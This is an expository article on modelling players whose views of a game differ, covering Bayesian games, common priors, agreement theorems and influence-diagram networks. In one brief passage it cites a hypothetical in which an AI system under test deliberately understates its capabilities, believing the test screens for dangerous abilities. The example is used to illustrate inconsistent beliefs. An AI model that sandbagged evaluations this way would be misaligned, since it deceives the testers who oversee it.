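# Modelling agents with mistaken or divergent models of a game

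## What a game model assumes its players share

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Economists apply it to auctions and price wars, and computer scientists to systems in which several programs act at once. A *game* is a description of such a situation. It lists the players, the actions open to each of them, what each can observe when choosing, and a number, the *payoff*, for how much each player values each possible outcome. Most of the theory assumes that all the players have this description, that they have it right, and that they know this about one another. Real players often don't meet these assumptions. A firm may misjudge a rival's costs, or a general may face a weapon he has never heard of. Since the 1960s economists, and later computer scientists, have built formal tools for players whose models of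 the game are wrong or merely different. The standard theory comes first here because those tools modify it.

### Games as tables and as trees

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show most of the apparatus. Two players throw at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, paper beats rock, and equal throws tie. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The *matrix form* of the game sets one player's actions against the other's, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

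| | Column player throws rock | Column player throws paper | Column player throws scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player throws rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Row player throws paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row player throws scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A *strategy* is a complete plan for choosing. It may be as simple as "always rock", or it may choose the throw at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A strategy's *expected payoff* is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the column player throws rock with probability *r*, paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s*. Rock then gives the row player an expected payoff of *s* − *p*, since it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper gives *r* − *s*, and scissors give *p* − *r*.

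A *best response* is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others do, or what the player believes they do. Against someone who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best response is paper, which gains an average of a quarter of a point per round. If the player is mistaken and the opponent actually throws scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each, paper loses an average of a quarter of a point per round.

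A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Rock-paper-scissors has only one. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the three throws have expected payoffs *s* − *p*, *r* − *s* and *p* − *r*. These add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative, and each player always has a throw that earns at least 0. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if either earned more than 0 in equilibrium, the other would earn less than 0 and could do better by switching. Both therefore earn exactly 0, and no throw earns more than 0 against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Since the three payoffs add up to zero and none is positive, all three are zero, so *r* = *p* = *s* = 1/3. The same holds for the other player. The *value* of the game, the row player's expected payoff in equilibrium,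 is 0.

A player who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability earns 0 on average against any opponent. This strategy gives up the quarter-point the player could earn against an opponent who favours rock. The guarantee of 0 also depends on the player being right about the rules.

The other standard description is a tree, or *extensive form*, which adds the order of moves and what players observe. Each node, where the tree branches, belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is an action, and each complete path ends in payoffs. In a tree for rock-paper-scissors, the row player can move first, in secret. The column player is then at one of three nodes but cannot tell which. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and they must all offer the same actions, because a difference would reveal which node the player had reached. A strategy assigns a choice,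 or a probability for each choice, to every information set. If the column player sees the row player's move, her information set splits into three and she can win every round, even though the moves and payoffs haven't changed.

### Common knowledge

The definition of a Nash equilibrium includes nothing about what the players know, but their knowledge matters when explaining why they would play one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has privately heard that the instructor will be late, and each may think that nobody else has heard. Once one of them mentions it aloud, the fact becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

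How many of these layers a player needs depends on the game. In a version of David Hume's story of two farmers, Fiona decides whether to help with Alan's harvest, and Alan then decides whether to return the help. Alan will have nothing to gain from helping by then, so Fiona doesn't help him. To reason this way, she needs to know that Alan maximises his own payoff and that he knows what the payoffs are. If the game has four alternating moves, the first player must reason about what the second expects the first to expect, which requires several more layers of knowledge about the game and about each other's rationality. Longer games require even more. Common knowledge supplies every layer at once, which is a large part of why theorists like it.

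*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) sets out the classical assumptions: every player knows the structure of the game, the players' beliefs about it are correct and agree with one another, they all reason about it in the same way, and each chooses whatever maximises expected payoff given those beliefs. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) points out that the modeller is also assumed to understand the game just as the players do. A single game therefore describes the situation, what each player takes the situation to be, and what each player takes the others to think.

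### Influence diagrams

Trees grow quickly, and several of the formalisms for mistaken players use a more compact picture instead. Its starting point is the *Bayesian network*, a graph of nodes and arrows in which no path of arrows leads back to its own beginning. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity and carries a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of its *parents*, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

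P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

An influence diagram adds one decision-maker to such a network. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced the *multi-agent influence diagram*, or MAID, which adds several. Its chance nodes, drawn as ovals, work as in a Bayesian network. Each decision node, drawn as a rectangle, belongs to a player who picks its value. Each utility node, drawn as a diamond, gives one player a payoff that depends on the node's parents, and a player's total payoff is the sum over her diamonds. An arrow into an oval or a diamond stands for dependence. An arrow into a rectangle, usually dashed, is an *information link*, which means the player sees the value of that parent before choosing.

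Koller and Milch's first example is a dispute between neighbours. Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, and Bob's tree is in the way. In the diagram, a rectangle represents Alice's decision whether to poison the tree. A solid arrow runs from it to an oval representing whether the tree falls sick. A dashed link runs from that oval to Bob's rectangle, his decision whether to call a tree doctor, because Bob can see that the tree is sick but not why. Solid arrows run from the sickness and from Bob's decision to a second oval, which represents whether the tree dies over the winter. Alice's second rectangle is her decision whether to build the patio. Dashed links run to it from Bob's decision, because she notices the doctor's visit, and from her own earlier decision, which she remembers. No link runs to it from either oval, because she cannot observe the tree's health. Alice's payoff depends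 on the patio and on whether the tree still blocks the view. Bob's depends on the doctor's fee and on whether the tree survives.

A *decision rule* gives a probability for each choice, for each combination of values that a player might observe. The table at a chance node has the same form, so fixing Bob's rule as "call the doctor if and only if the tree is sick" turns his rectangle into an ordinary oval with an ordinary table. Fixing Alice's two rules as well removes the remaining rectangles and leaves a Bayesian network, from which anyone can compute the probability that the tree dies, or either neighbour's expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of rules such that neither neighbour could raise their own expected payoff by replacing only their own rules.

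The multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) for rock-paper-scissors has two rectangles for the players' decisions, two diamonds for their payoffs, and an arrow from each rectangle to each diamond. Adding a dashed arrow from the row player's decision to the column player's means that the column player sees the row player's move before choosing.

Koller and Milch proved that a MAID and the tree constructed from it give the same payoffs under every combination of strategies. The saving in size can be large. In their example of landowners who build one after another along a new road, the diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners and the tree grows exponentially. (For lopsided games, where some choices cut off most of the others, the advantage can go the other way.)

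The patio story also shows that some disagreements between players about each other are harmless, and that the structure of the game determines which. Before poisoning the tree, Alice has to predict what Bob will do when he finds it sick. Bob does not have to predict or guess what Alice did, because once he sees that the tree is sick, its chance of survival does not depend on how it got that way. In Koller and Milch's terms, Alice's decision strategically relies on Bob's, but his does not rely on hers. Bob could wrongly believe that Alice would never poison the tree and still decide correctly whether to call the doctor.

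### How the players' models come apart

Each part of the shared description can fail separately. Rock-paper-scissors supplies an example of each failure:

- Wrong probabilities: the players settle ties with a coin that one of them takes for fair, and it lands heads two times in three.
- Wrong payoffs: a child plays to win against a father who, unknown to the child, would rather lose.
- Missing actions: in some places players may also throw a well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper, and a visitor has never heard of it.
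- Imagined actions: a player who grew up with the well guards against it in a game that does not allow it.
- Missing players: a bystander with money on the match signals to one player, and the other thinks only two people are involved.
- Wrong beliefs about who sees what: a player thinks the throws are simultaneous, and the opponent is watching his hand in a mirror.
- Wrong beliefs about others' beliefs: both players know about the well, and one wrongly supposes that the other does not.
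- Wrong beliefs about how others decide: a player expects the opponent to repeat any throw that has just won, while the opponent is rolling a die.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, sorted such gaps into only three kinds. Players may lack information about which physical outcomes follow from their choices, about how much they or others value those outcomes, or about which strategies are available. He called ignorance of the rules of the game *incomplete information* and ignorance of moves already made *imperfect information*. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has complete but imperfect information.

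Harsanyi also saw why the subject had made so little progress. If I do not know your payoffs, my choice depends on what I expect them to be, on what I think you expect mine to be, and so on without end. Game theorists now call this sequence of expectations a *belief hierarchy*. Harsanyi proposed representing each player's whole hierarchy with a single label, the player's *type*.

Harsanyi also combined his three kinds of ignorance into one. A player who doubts whether an opponent can use some strategy may instead treat it as available but so bad for the opponent that the opponent will never choose it. This works as long as the player has thought of the strategy. Halpern and Rêgo object that all such techniques assume every player is aware of every possible move.

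Their example distinguishes three conditions that are easy to confuse. Player A can move down, which ends the game with a payoff of 1 for each player, or across, which gives B the next move. If B then moves down, A gets 2 and B gets 3; if B moves across, A gets 0 and B gets 2. In one Nash equilibrium, A moves across and B moves down.

If A is *uncertain* and gives probability *q* to B's moving down, moving across is worth 2*q* to her, so she should do it if *q* is more than one half. Even if B then moves across, A has made no mistake. If A is *wrong* because she has misread B's payoffs and is sure that B would move across, she moves down and both get 1. If A is *unaware* that B has a second move at all, she also moves down, so her behaviour is the same as when she is wrong.

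If A mistakenly thinks a move will never be made, it is still in her game tree and she can plan for it, whereas if she is unaware of the move, she can neither plan for it nor ask what it would be worth to her. Halpern and Rêgo argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong concept for the unaware A. In an equilibrium, each player would keep her strategy even after learning the others' strategies, but A cannot contemplate the strategy that B has in mind. Others can also profit from this kind of unawareness. Halpern and Rêgo mention companies that count on customers not realising that they can complain.

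### The modeller's game and the players' games

When players' models of a game differ, the word "game" is ambiguous. The *objective game* is the game actually being played, as an outside modeller describes it. A *subjective game* is the game as one player understands it, correctly or not.

The visitor who has never heard of the well throws rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, which is the equilibrium of her subjective game and which she believes is perfectly safe. Her opponent throws the well, which beats two of her three throws and loses to the third, and so earns a third of a point on average. Both players act sensibly on what they believe, but their strategies are not an equilibrium of either game. The well does not exist in her game, and in the objective game the best response to it is paper every time.

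Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, describe the same pattern in a hypothetical test of an AI system. The human tester knows the system's capabilities and wants to find out whether it reports them honestly. The system thinks the test checks for dangerous capabilities and that the tester can learn about them only from its report. A highly capable system then has reason to understate its abilities, and the tester, who sees the lie, refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the tester's game or of the system's.

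The word "objective" is slightly too strong here. Halpern and Rêgo stipulate an omniscient modeller, which is legitimate in mathematics, but no real modeller is omniscient. Foxabbott and colleagues allow that their ground-truth model may be only the outside modeller's beliefs about the situation. On that reading, calling a player mistaken means that her description differs from the modeller's, and the modeller could be the one in error.

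Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, went further and argued that a good model should contain the relevant factors as the decision-makers perceive them, which need not match the physical rules of the world. This works well when everybody shares a misperception. If both players believe that a biased coin is fair, a model with a fair coin predicts their choices better than a model with the true odds, though it will get their winnings wrong. But his advice gives no single answer when the players perceive different things, as the visitor and her opponent do. Halpern and Rêgo respond by replacing the single model with a collection of games, one for the modeller and one for each game that some player, in some circumstance, takes to be the true one.

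## Bayesian games and the common prior

Halpern and Rêgo use a collection of games to keep each player's view separate. Harsanyi's method, still the default in economics, combines the views into one game by treating each as a possible outcome of a lottery that every player understands.

Harsanyi illustrated the method with two firms that compete on price. Neither knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other has found out about its own. Harsanyi added four chance moves before the firms set their prices. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, and two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees only its own two results, but both know the odds of every combination. This turns their incomplete information about the rules into imperfect information about the chance moves, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

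### Types and Bayesian equilibrium

A *Bayesian game* has a set of players, each with possible actions and possible types. A player's payoff can depend on everybody's types and actions. In *Bayesian Games*, Endriss (2024) gives the example of an auction where the value of winning depends on how much the rival bidders know. Each type also comes with beliefs about the other players' types. Player *i*, when of type t_i, assigns probability p_i(t_−i | t_i) to the others having types t_−i.

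A child plays rock-paper-scissors against a father who may prefer to lose. The father has two possible types. The competitive father has the usual payoffs, and the indulgent father has them reversed. The child always wants to win and thinks the father is indulgent with probability 3/4.

A strategy in a Bayesian game assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every type. A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a profile of strategies in which every type of every player plays a best response, given that type's beliefs. In symbols, whatever action type t_i plays must maximise

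Σ p_i(t_−i | t_i) × u_i(a_i, σ_−i(t_−i), t_i, t_−i)

where the sum runs over the others' possible types, σ_−i(t_−i) is what those types do, and u_i is player *i*'s payoff.

In one equilibrium of the family game, the child throws rock, the indulgent father throws scissors and the competitive father throws paper. Each father gets exactly what he wants against rock. The child's rock beats scissors three times in four and loses to paper one time in four, for an expected payoff of 1/2. Scissors would earn the child 1/4, and paper would lose 3/4. (In another equilibrium, everybody throws all three with equal probability.)

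If the father really is indulgent, the competitive father exists only as a possibility in the child's mind. The model must still specify what the competitive father would throw, because the child's choice depends on it. Reinhard Selten suggested a version to Harsanyi that makes this explicit by treating every type as a separate player. All the types choose, and then a lottery decides which of them actually play. In this version, the family game has three players. Selten also pointed out that his version works even when the types' beliefs do not fit any single lottery.

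Game theorists distinguish the *ex-ante* stage, before the lottery, from the *interim* stage, when each player knows only their own type. If everybody agrees on the odds, a player can plan at either stage with the same result. Before learning his type, the father would weight his payoff as an indulgent father by 3/4 and his payoff as a competitive father by 1/4. Each part of that sum depends only on what that type throws, so the plan that maximises the sum also maximises both parts. Without agreed odds, only the interim stage has a clear meaning. Foxabbott and colleagues note that there is then no distribution from which chance could select the situation, and they leave open how the situation arises. They adapt a theorem from a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir to prove that a Bayesian equilibrium still exists without agreed odds if there are finitely many states and actions and no player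 forgets anything.

Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, distinguishes two interpretations of the lottery. In one, chance makes an actual first move, such as dealing cards, and the players see different parts of the result. In the other, the players do not know the game, and the lottery only represents their beliefs. Under both, Harsanyi's method replaces the assumption that the original game is common knowledge with the assumption that the Bayesian game is common knowledge, or at least true and believed at every layer. The players may disagree about which state they are in, but they all have the same list of possible states and know what each type believes.

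### How one type holds an infinite hierarchy

Suppose the child also has two types, trusting and wary, and that the types occur together with these probabilities:

| | Indulgent father | Competitive father |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting child** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Wary child** | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A trusting child thinks the father is indulgent with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 3/4, and a wary child thinks so with probability 1/3. An indulgent father thinks the child is trusting with probability 0.6, and a competitive father thinks so with probability 0.2.

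The trusting child's belief about the father's type is a first-order belief. The child's second-order belief is that, with probability 3/4, the father gives 0.6 to the child being trusting and, with probability 1/4, he gives it 0.2. The third-order belief has the same form, with "being trusting" replaced by "believing what a trusting child believes about the father's type". The four numbers in the table determine beliefs of every order, without end, because each type's beliefs are about other types, which have beliefs of their own.

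MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* builds the layers in the opposite direction, from the bottom up. Let Θ be the set of facts in doubt, and write Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over a set X. A first-order belief is a member of Δ(Θ). A second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each made up of a fact and a first-order belief of the other player. With two players, the general rule is

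X₀ = Θ, Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × Δ(Xₙ₋₁)

and a belief hierarchy consists of one distribution over each Xₙ.

Every type therefore produces a hierarchy. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that, under technical conditions on Θ, every reasonable hierarchy also defines a type. A hierarchy is reasonable if its layers agree with one another and the player is sure that the other players' layers agree too, sure that the others are sure of this, and so on. For example, if a player's second-order belief gives some fact a probability of 0.7, the first-order belief must do the same.

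The layers then describe a single distribution in more and more detail. Similarly, someone who states the probabilities for the first coin toss, then for the first two, then for the first three, and so on without contradiction, fixes one distribution over infinite sequences of tosses. In the same way, a hierarchy whose layers agree amounts to one distribution over the facts and the other player's hierarchies. If T is the set of all such hierarchies, each member of T corresponds to exactly one member of Δ(Θ × T). The set T is the *universal type space*, and every type in every smaller model, including the four in the table, corresponds to one of its members.

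Harsanyi's labels therefore capture everything that the players believe about the facts in Θ and about each other's beliefs. But the modeller has to supply Θ, and every player's beliefs are defined over the whole set.

### The common prior

All four beliefs in the family game come from one table, which is their common prior. For the general definition, let a *state* be a full description of the game and of everybody's beliefs, like one cell of the table. Let P_i(s′ | s) be the probability that player *i* gives to state s′ when the actual state is s. A distribution p is a common prior if

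p(s′) = Σ P_i(s′ | s) p(s), summing over all states s,

for every state s′ and every player *i*. In words, averaging a player's beliefs over all the states, weighted by p, has to give back p.

Only a trusting child gives any probability to the state with a trusting child and an indulgent father. The child is trusting with probability 0.4 and then gives the state probability 3/4, so the sum is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, as in the table. Dividing by 0.4 gives 3/4 = 0.3 / 0.4, which is Bayes' rule. For players who know their own beliefs, the condition therefore means that everyone started from p and updated on their own type.

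Harsanyi called beliefs of this kind "consistent". Players with consistent beliefs can be uncertain or unlucky, but if the actual state has positive prior probability, they cannot be sure of something false, because updating on their own type never reduces that state's probability to zero.

In the example of the AI system that mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities, the tester is sure of the actual state and the system is sure of an imagined one. In the imagined state, both would be sure of that state. The system gives the actual state zero probability in both cases, so the condition forces p(actual) = 0 and p(imagined) = 1. This prior satisfies the equation but gives zero probability to the situation being modelled, so Foxabbott and colleagues class the example as inconsistent.

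### Bets and agreement

Consistency also limits what players can openly disagree about. Suppose Ann thinks a coin will land heads with probability 0.7, Bob thinks 0.4, and they can bet 1 each at even odds. Ann expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by backing heads, and Bob expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by backing tails. Both want to bet, even though their combined gain is always zero.

Ann and Bob cannot both expect to gain from the bet if they have a common prior and no private information. Both would then give heads the same probability *h*, so Ann would expect 2*h* − 1 from backing heads and Bob 1 − 2*h* from backing tails. These add up to zero, so they cannot both be positive.

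Private information can produce the same numbers from a common prior. Suppose Ann and Bob both start with a probability of 1/2 for heads, then Ann gets a private clue that favours heads by 7 to 3 and Bob gets one that favours tails by 3 to 2. If the clues are independent given how the coin lands, and each person announces their new probability, both can combine the clues. The odds on heads become 7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9, a probability of about 0.61, so Bob no longer wants to bet on tails.

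Robert Aumann proved the general result in 1976. If two people, Ann and Bob, have a common prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Ann's knowledge sorts the states into groups, and she cannot tell apart the states within a group. Bob's knowledge sorts them into groups of his own. If their probabilities *a* and *b* are common knowledge, there is a set M of states, containing the actual one, that consists of whole groups of Ann's and also of whole groups of Bob's. Ann's probability is *a* in each of her groups in M, so the prior probability of the event given M is *a*. By the same reasoning it is *b*, so *a* = *b*.

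Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this to markets in 1982. Suppose traders share a prior, do not seek risk, and have already traded until no further exchange would benefit everyone, and each then receives private news. If it becomes common knowledge that everyone would accept some new trade, nobody can strictly gain from it, and traders who dislike risk will not trade at all. This is because an offer to sell gives the buyer information that makes them less willing to buy.

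Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, counts the volume of trade in financial assets as evidence against the assumption. It is some evidence, but people also trade because they need cash or want to spread their risks, and the theorem allows for such trades.

The converse also holds, so players have a common prior exactly when it can never be common knowledge that they all expect to gain from the same bet. According to Hellman (2011), Morris proved this for finite type spaces in 1994, Feinberg proved it independently for compact ones, and Samet gave the most accessible proof.

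The family game shows how inconsistent beliefs open the way to such a bet. Raise the trusting child's probability for an indulgent father from 3/4 to 9/10 and leave the other three types' beliefs alone. Now let the father pay the child these amounts, where a negative number means that the child pays:

| | Indulgent father | Competitive father |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting child** | 2 | −14 |
| **Wary child** | −4 | 3 |

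The trusting child expects to gain 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 14 = 0.4. The wary child expects to gain 2/3, and both types of father expect to gain 0.4, so every type accepts in every state. Under the original beliefs, the trusting child would expect to lose 2 and would refuse.

Hellman repeats Samet's reservation about this result, which is that the absence of such a bet shows that a common prior exists but does not express the prior itself in a meaningful way. The bets can also be unrealistically large. According to *Almost Common Priors*, when the players' priors differ by less than about one part in a billion, a bet from which everybody expects to gain more than a few pennies may put billions of dollars at stake in some states. Players with limited budgets and such small disagreements would act much as if they had a common prior.

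### How rare consistent beliefs are

Maschler, Solan and Zamir remark, in a passage that Foxabbott and colleagues quote, that consistent situations have measure zero among all the possible ones. The family game shows why. The trusting child's odds on an indulgent father are 3 and the wary child's are 1/2. The indulgent father's odds on a trusting child are 3/2 and the competitive father's are 1/4. For a common prior to exist, the trusting child's odds times the competitive father's must equal the wary child's times the indulgent father's. Here both products are 3/4, but four numbers picked at random would satisfy the equation with probability zero.

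The gap widens with more players. With *n* players who have two types each, a common prior involves 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, while the players' separate beliefs involve *n*(2ⁿ − 2). The counts are 3 and 4 for two players, 7 and 18 for three, and 1,023 and 10,220 for ten. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proved that beliefs consistent with a common prior have measure zero, and that the ratio of their dimension to that of all possible beliefs tends to zero as the number of players grows.

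This shows that a common prior is a restriction, and a modeller who asks each player separately for their beliefs should expect the answers to be inconsistent. It does not show that people's actual beliefs are inconsistent, because people don't pick beliefs at random. Two people who have counted the same deck will both give the ace of spades a probability of 1/52, even though the set of pairs of equal probabilities also has measure zero.

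The result also depends on what the players can observe. Suppose everybody knows that a wary child never has an indulgent father. Three cells of the table remain, and only the trusting child and the competitive father are still uncertain about the other's type. Whatever odds these two assign, some common prior fits them both, as long as neither rules out a remaining possibility. Hellman and Samet (2012) generalise this in *How common are common priors?* They call an information structure "tight" if, in some state, it is common knowledge that anything more a single player learned would add to what is common knowledge. The three-cell table is tight. The set of beliefs consistent with a common prior is topologically large for tight structures and topologically small for all others.

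The hierarchies that come from a common prior have measure zero in the universal type space, but every hierarchy is close to some of them. For any hierarchy and any finite number of layers, some hierarchy with a common prior has nearly the same beliefs up to that layer. Ann and Bob could disagree about the coin, know that they disagree, know that they know it, and so on for a thousand layers, and still have a common prior, because only common knowledge of the disagreement rules one out.

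### The dispute over the assumption

Some of game theory's main results depend on the common prior. One concerns a game in which Ann and Bob can each yield or push. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one pushes, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both push, both get 0. Hédoin supposes they share the belief that they never both push and that the other three outcomes are equally likely. If Ann is about to push, she is sure Bob will yield, so pushing gets her 5 and yielding would get her 4. If she is about to yield, she thinks Bob is equally likely to yield or push, so either choice would get her 2.5 on average. The same holds for Bob, so neither has a reason to change. Each earns 10/3 on average, compared with 2.5 in the game's mixed equilibrium.

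Game theorists call such a pattern a *correlated equilibrium*. Aumann proved in 1987 that players must play one if they maximise expected payoff in every state and share a prior over everything, including their own choices. They need not do so if their priors differ.

The main argument for the common prior assumption is the "Harsanyi doctrine". Two perfectly rational people with the same information have no grounds to disagree, so any difference in their beliefs must come from a difference in information. A more practical argument is that economists could explain anything if they could give each person a different prior.

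Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept personal utilities but not truly personal probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, on which they rely, derives both separately for each person. Economists aren't expected to explain why one person likes apples more than another. The objection that "anything goes" if priors can differ would apply equally to tastes, as Hédoin also argues.

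In 1998 Faruk Gul criticized the assumption on different grounds, asking what the prior represents. If it is a belief that the players held before they received their private information, nothing guarantees that they all held the same one or knew each other's. There may instead have been no earlier stage, only the players' present belief hierarchies. The prior is then just a notational device for writing those hierarchies down, and Gul saw no clear meaning in requiring it to be common.

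Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, since axiomatic arguments often depend on situations that never occurred. He described a model in which people with the same information have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule, and proved that they must have a common prior. He added that he knew of no evidence or argument for people who openly hold different priors.

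Hédoin finds this circular, because the premise that equal information means equal probabilities restates the common prior assumption. His criticism of the proof seems right, but his counterexample is weaker. He says that sports bettors disagree despite having the same information, but they may know different things about a team, and many of them bet for fun.

His better argument concerns what the beliefs are about. Ann and Bob could both learn the odds of a coin by watching it land many times, but the right probability for what Bob will do depends on what Bob believes, including what he believes about Ann. Even if there were rational criteria for choosing a prior, Ann could safely apply them to Bob's behaviour only if she expected Bob to use them too, and rationality alone does not assure her of that. Hédoin reports that Herbert Gintis traces common priors to a common culture. On that view,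 a common prior is a fact about particular groups of people, and a modeller would need evidence that the players belong to such a group.

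## Networks of influence diagrams

A Bayesian game represents everything a player thinks by a type, which is only a label. The table for the family game gives the probability that the trusting child assigns to an indulgent father, but it doesn't show the game as the child sees it. Gal and Pfeffer's *networks of influence diagrams* (NIDs) can represent such views explicitly. An NID is a graph whose nodes, called *blocks*, are themselves multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs). Each block is a mental model that a player may use to make a decision or attribute to another player, and arrows between the blocks show who attributes which model to whom. *A Language for Modeling Agents' Decision Making Processes in Games* (2003) introduced the idea and proposed using it to calculate how much a player loses by relying on an incorrect model.

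### Blocks and Mod nodes

Their main example is a moment in a baseball game. Alice manages the batting team and can order a runner to steal, which means running for the next base during the pitch. Bob manages the pitching team and can order a pitch-out, which makes a stealing runner easier to catch but puts his team at a disadvantage if nobody runs. They choose at the same time, and both know which team is ahead.

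A runner who steals is out with probability 0.8 if Bob pitches out and 0.6 if he does not. When Alice's team is ahead, a successful steal is worth 110 to her. An out costs her 60 after a pitch-out and 80 otherwise. Stealing against a pitch-out therefore earns her 0.2 × 110 − 0.8 × 60 = −26 on average. Her four expected payoffs are:

| | Bob pitches out | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice steals** | −26 | −4 |
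| **Alice does not** | 10 | 0 |

Bob's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed. Alice is better off not stealing whatever Bob does, so in the only equilibrium she does not steal and Bob does not pitch out. The payoffs change when Bob's team is ahead, but the equilibrium stays the same. Gal and Pfeffer give a different equilibrium, in which Alice steals with probability 0.2 when she is ahead and Bob pitches out with probability 0.3. That equilibrium does not follow from their payoff tables, and neither do their solutions to the later baseball examples. The solutions that do follow from the tables are simpler, and the formalism works the same way with them.

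Now suppose experts publicly advise Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out. A manager who follows the advice can blame the experts if it goes wrong. Bob thinks Alice will follow it with probability 0.7 and otherwise decide for herself, and Alice thinks the same about Bob.

The network for this story has three blocks. The *top-level* block is the MAID for the game itself. Block S is the same except that Alice's decision node (a rectangle) is replaced by a chance node (an oval) that gives stealing probability 1. Block P instead replaces Bob's decision node with a chance node that gives the pitch-out probability 1. The blocks are connected by a new kind of chance node, the *Mod node*, whose possible values are blocks. The node Mod[Bob, Steal] represents the block that Bob thinks Alice is using to decide whether to steal. In the top-level block, it gives S probability 0.7 and the top-level block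 itself 0.3. Mod[Alice, PitchOut] likewise gives P probability 0.7.

Every decision in a block has one Mod node for each player there, including the player who makes the decision. Mod[Alice, Steal] is the block that Alice thinks she is using herself, which in this story is certainly the top-level one. Any block with positive probability in a Mod node must contain that node's decision. If the decision is a rectangle in that block, the player works out the best choice there, and if it is an oval, the player follows a fixed rule.

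The picture of the whole network shows each such attribution as an arrow from one block to another, labelled with the player who makes the attribution and the decision it concerns. The arrow from the top-level block to S is labelled "Bob, Steal", and the arrow to P is labelled "Alice, PitchOut".

Mod nodes are otherwise ordinary ovals, so they can depend on other nodes and share causes. In another of the paper's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol vote on which of them will chair a committee, and Alice suspects that Bob and Carol have a pact. One oval represents this possibility, with probability 0.2 of no pact, 0.3 of a pact to elect Bob and 0.5 of a pact to elect Carol. The Mod nodes for Bob's and Carol's votes both depend on it, and whichever of them is supposed to support the other defects with probability 0.1. Alice therefore assigns probability 0.45 to both voting for Carol under a pact,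 0.27 to both voting for Bob under a pact, 0.08 to a defection that splits the vote, and 0.2 to there being no pact. If the two Mod nodes had no common cause, Alice could not treat the votes as coordinated.

The arrows between blocks may form a cycle. In one block, Bob may believe that Alice uses a second block to decide whether to steal, and in the second, Alice may believe that Bob uses the first to decide whether to pitch out. Following this cycle generates an infinite belief hierarchy from two blocks, much as the four types did in the family game. Gal and Pfeffer forbid only a cycle in which one player models herself, for the same decision, at every step. If Alice believes in one block that she uses a second to make a decision, and believes in the second that she uses the first to make it, her decision depends on itself and is never determined.

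### Conversion to a single diagram

To solve a network, Gal and Pfeffer convert it into one large MAID, to which the usual definition of Nash equilibrium applies. The conversion works as follows:

1. Copy the ovals and diamonds of every block. A node that no decision affects, such as which team is ahead, gets one copy per block. A node that lies downstream of a decision gets one copy for each player, because players who expect different decisions also expect different consequences.
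2. For each decision in a block, draw a rectangle in which its owner chooses a best response. The owner sees her own copies of whatever she would see in the original block.
3. For each player, add an oval for the action that this player expects. The owner's oval normally takes its value from her rectangle, and another player's oval normally takes its value from the owner's.
4. Use the Mod nodes as switches. When Mod[Bob, Steal] has the value S, Bob's oval for the steal takes its value from block S instead.

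The three baseball blocks have 14 nodes in total, and the resulting diagram has 21. In general, the diagram's size is at most the block size times the number of blocks times the number of players.

On Bob's side of the diagram, the oval for the steal takes its value from S, where Alice steals, with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3 it takes its value from Alice's own oval in the top-level block, where she does not steal because not stealing is better for her whatever Bob does. When Alice is ahead, Bob expects 0.7 × 26 − 0.3 × 10 = 15.2 from a pitch-out and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 without one, so he pitches out.

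Alice keeps her runner still, and Bob loses 10. He would have lost nothing had he known how she was deciding, so the whole loss comes from his wrong model. Alice correctly predicts his pitch-out, but mostly for the wrong reason. She attributes it to obedience with probability 0.7, but he is thinking for himself.

The conversion must produce a diagram whose arrows don't form a cycle, since a MAID cannot contain one. In the cyclic network described earlier, Bob's oval for the steal in one block depends on Alice's oval in the other, which depends on her rectangle. The chain of dependence stops there, because arrows into a rectangle come only from things the player sees, and Alice does not see Bob's decision before making her own. Her expectations about Bob still influence her choice, but through the payoffs she maximises in equilibrium rather than through an arrow.

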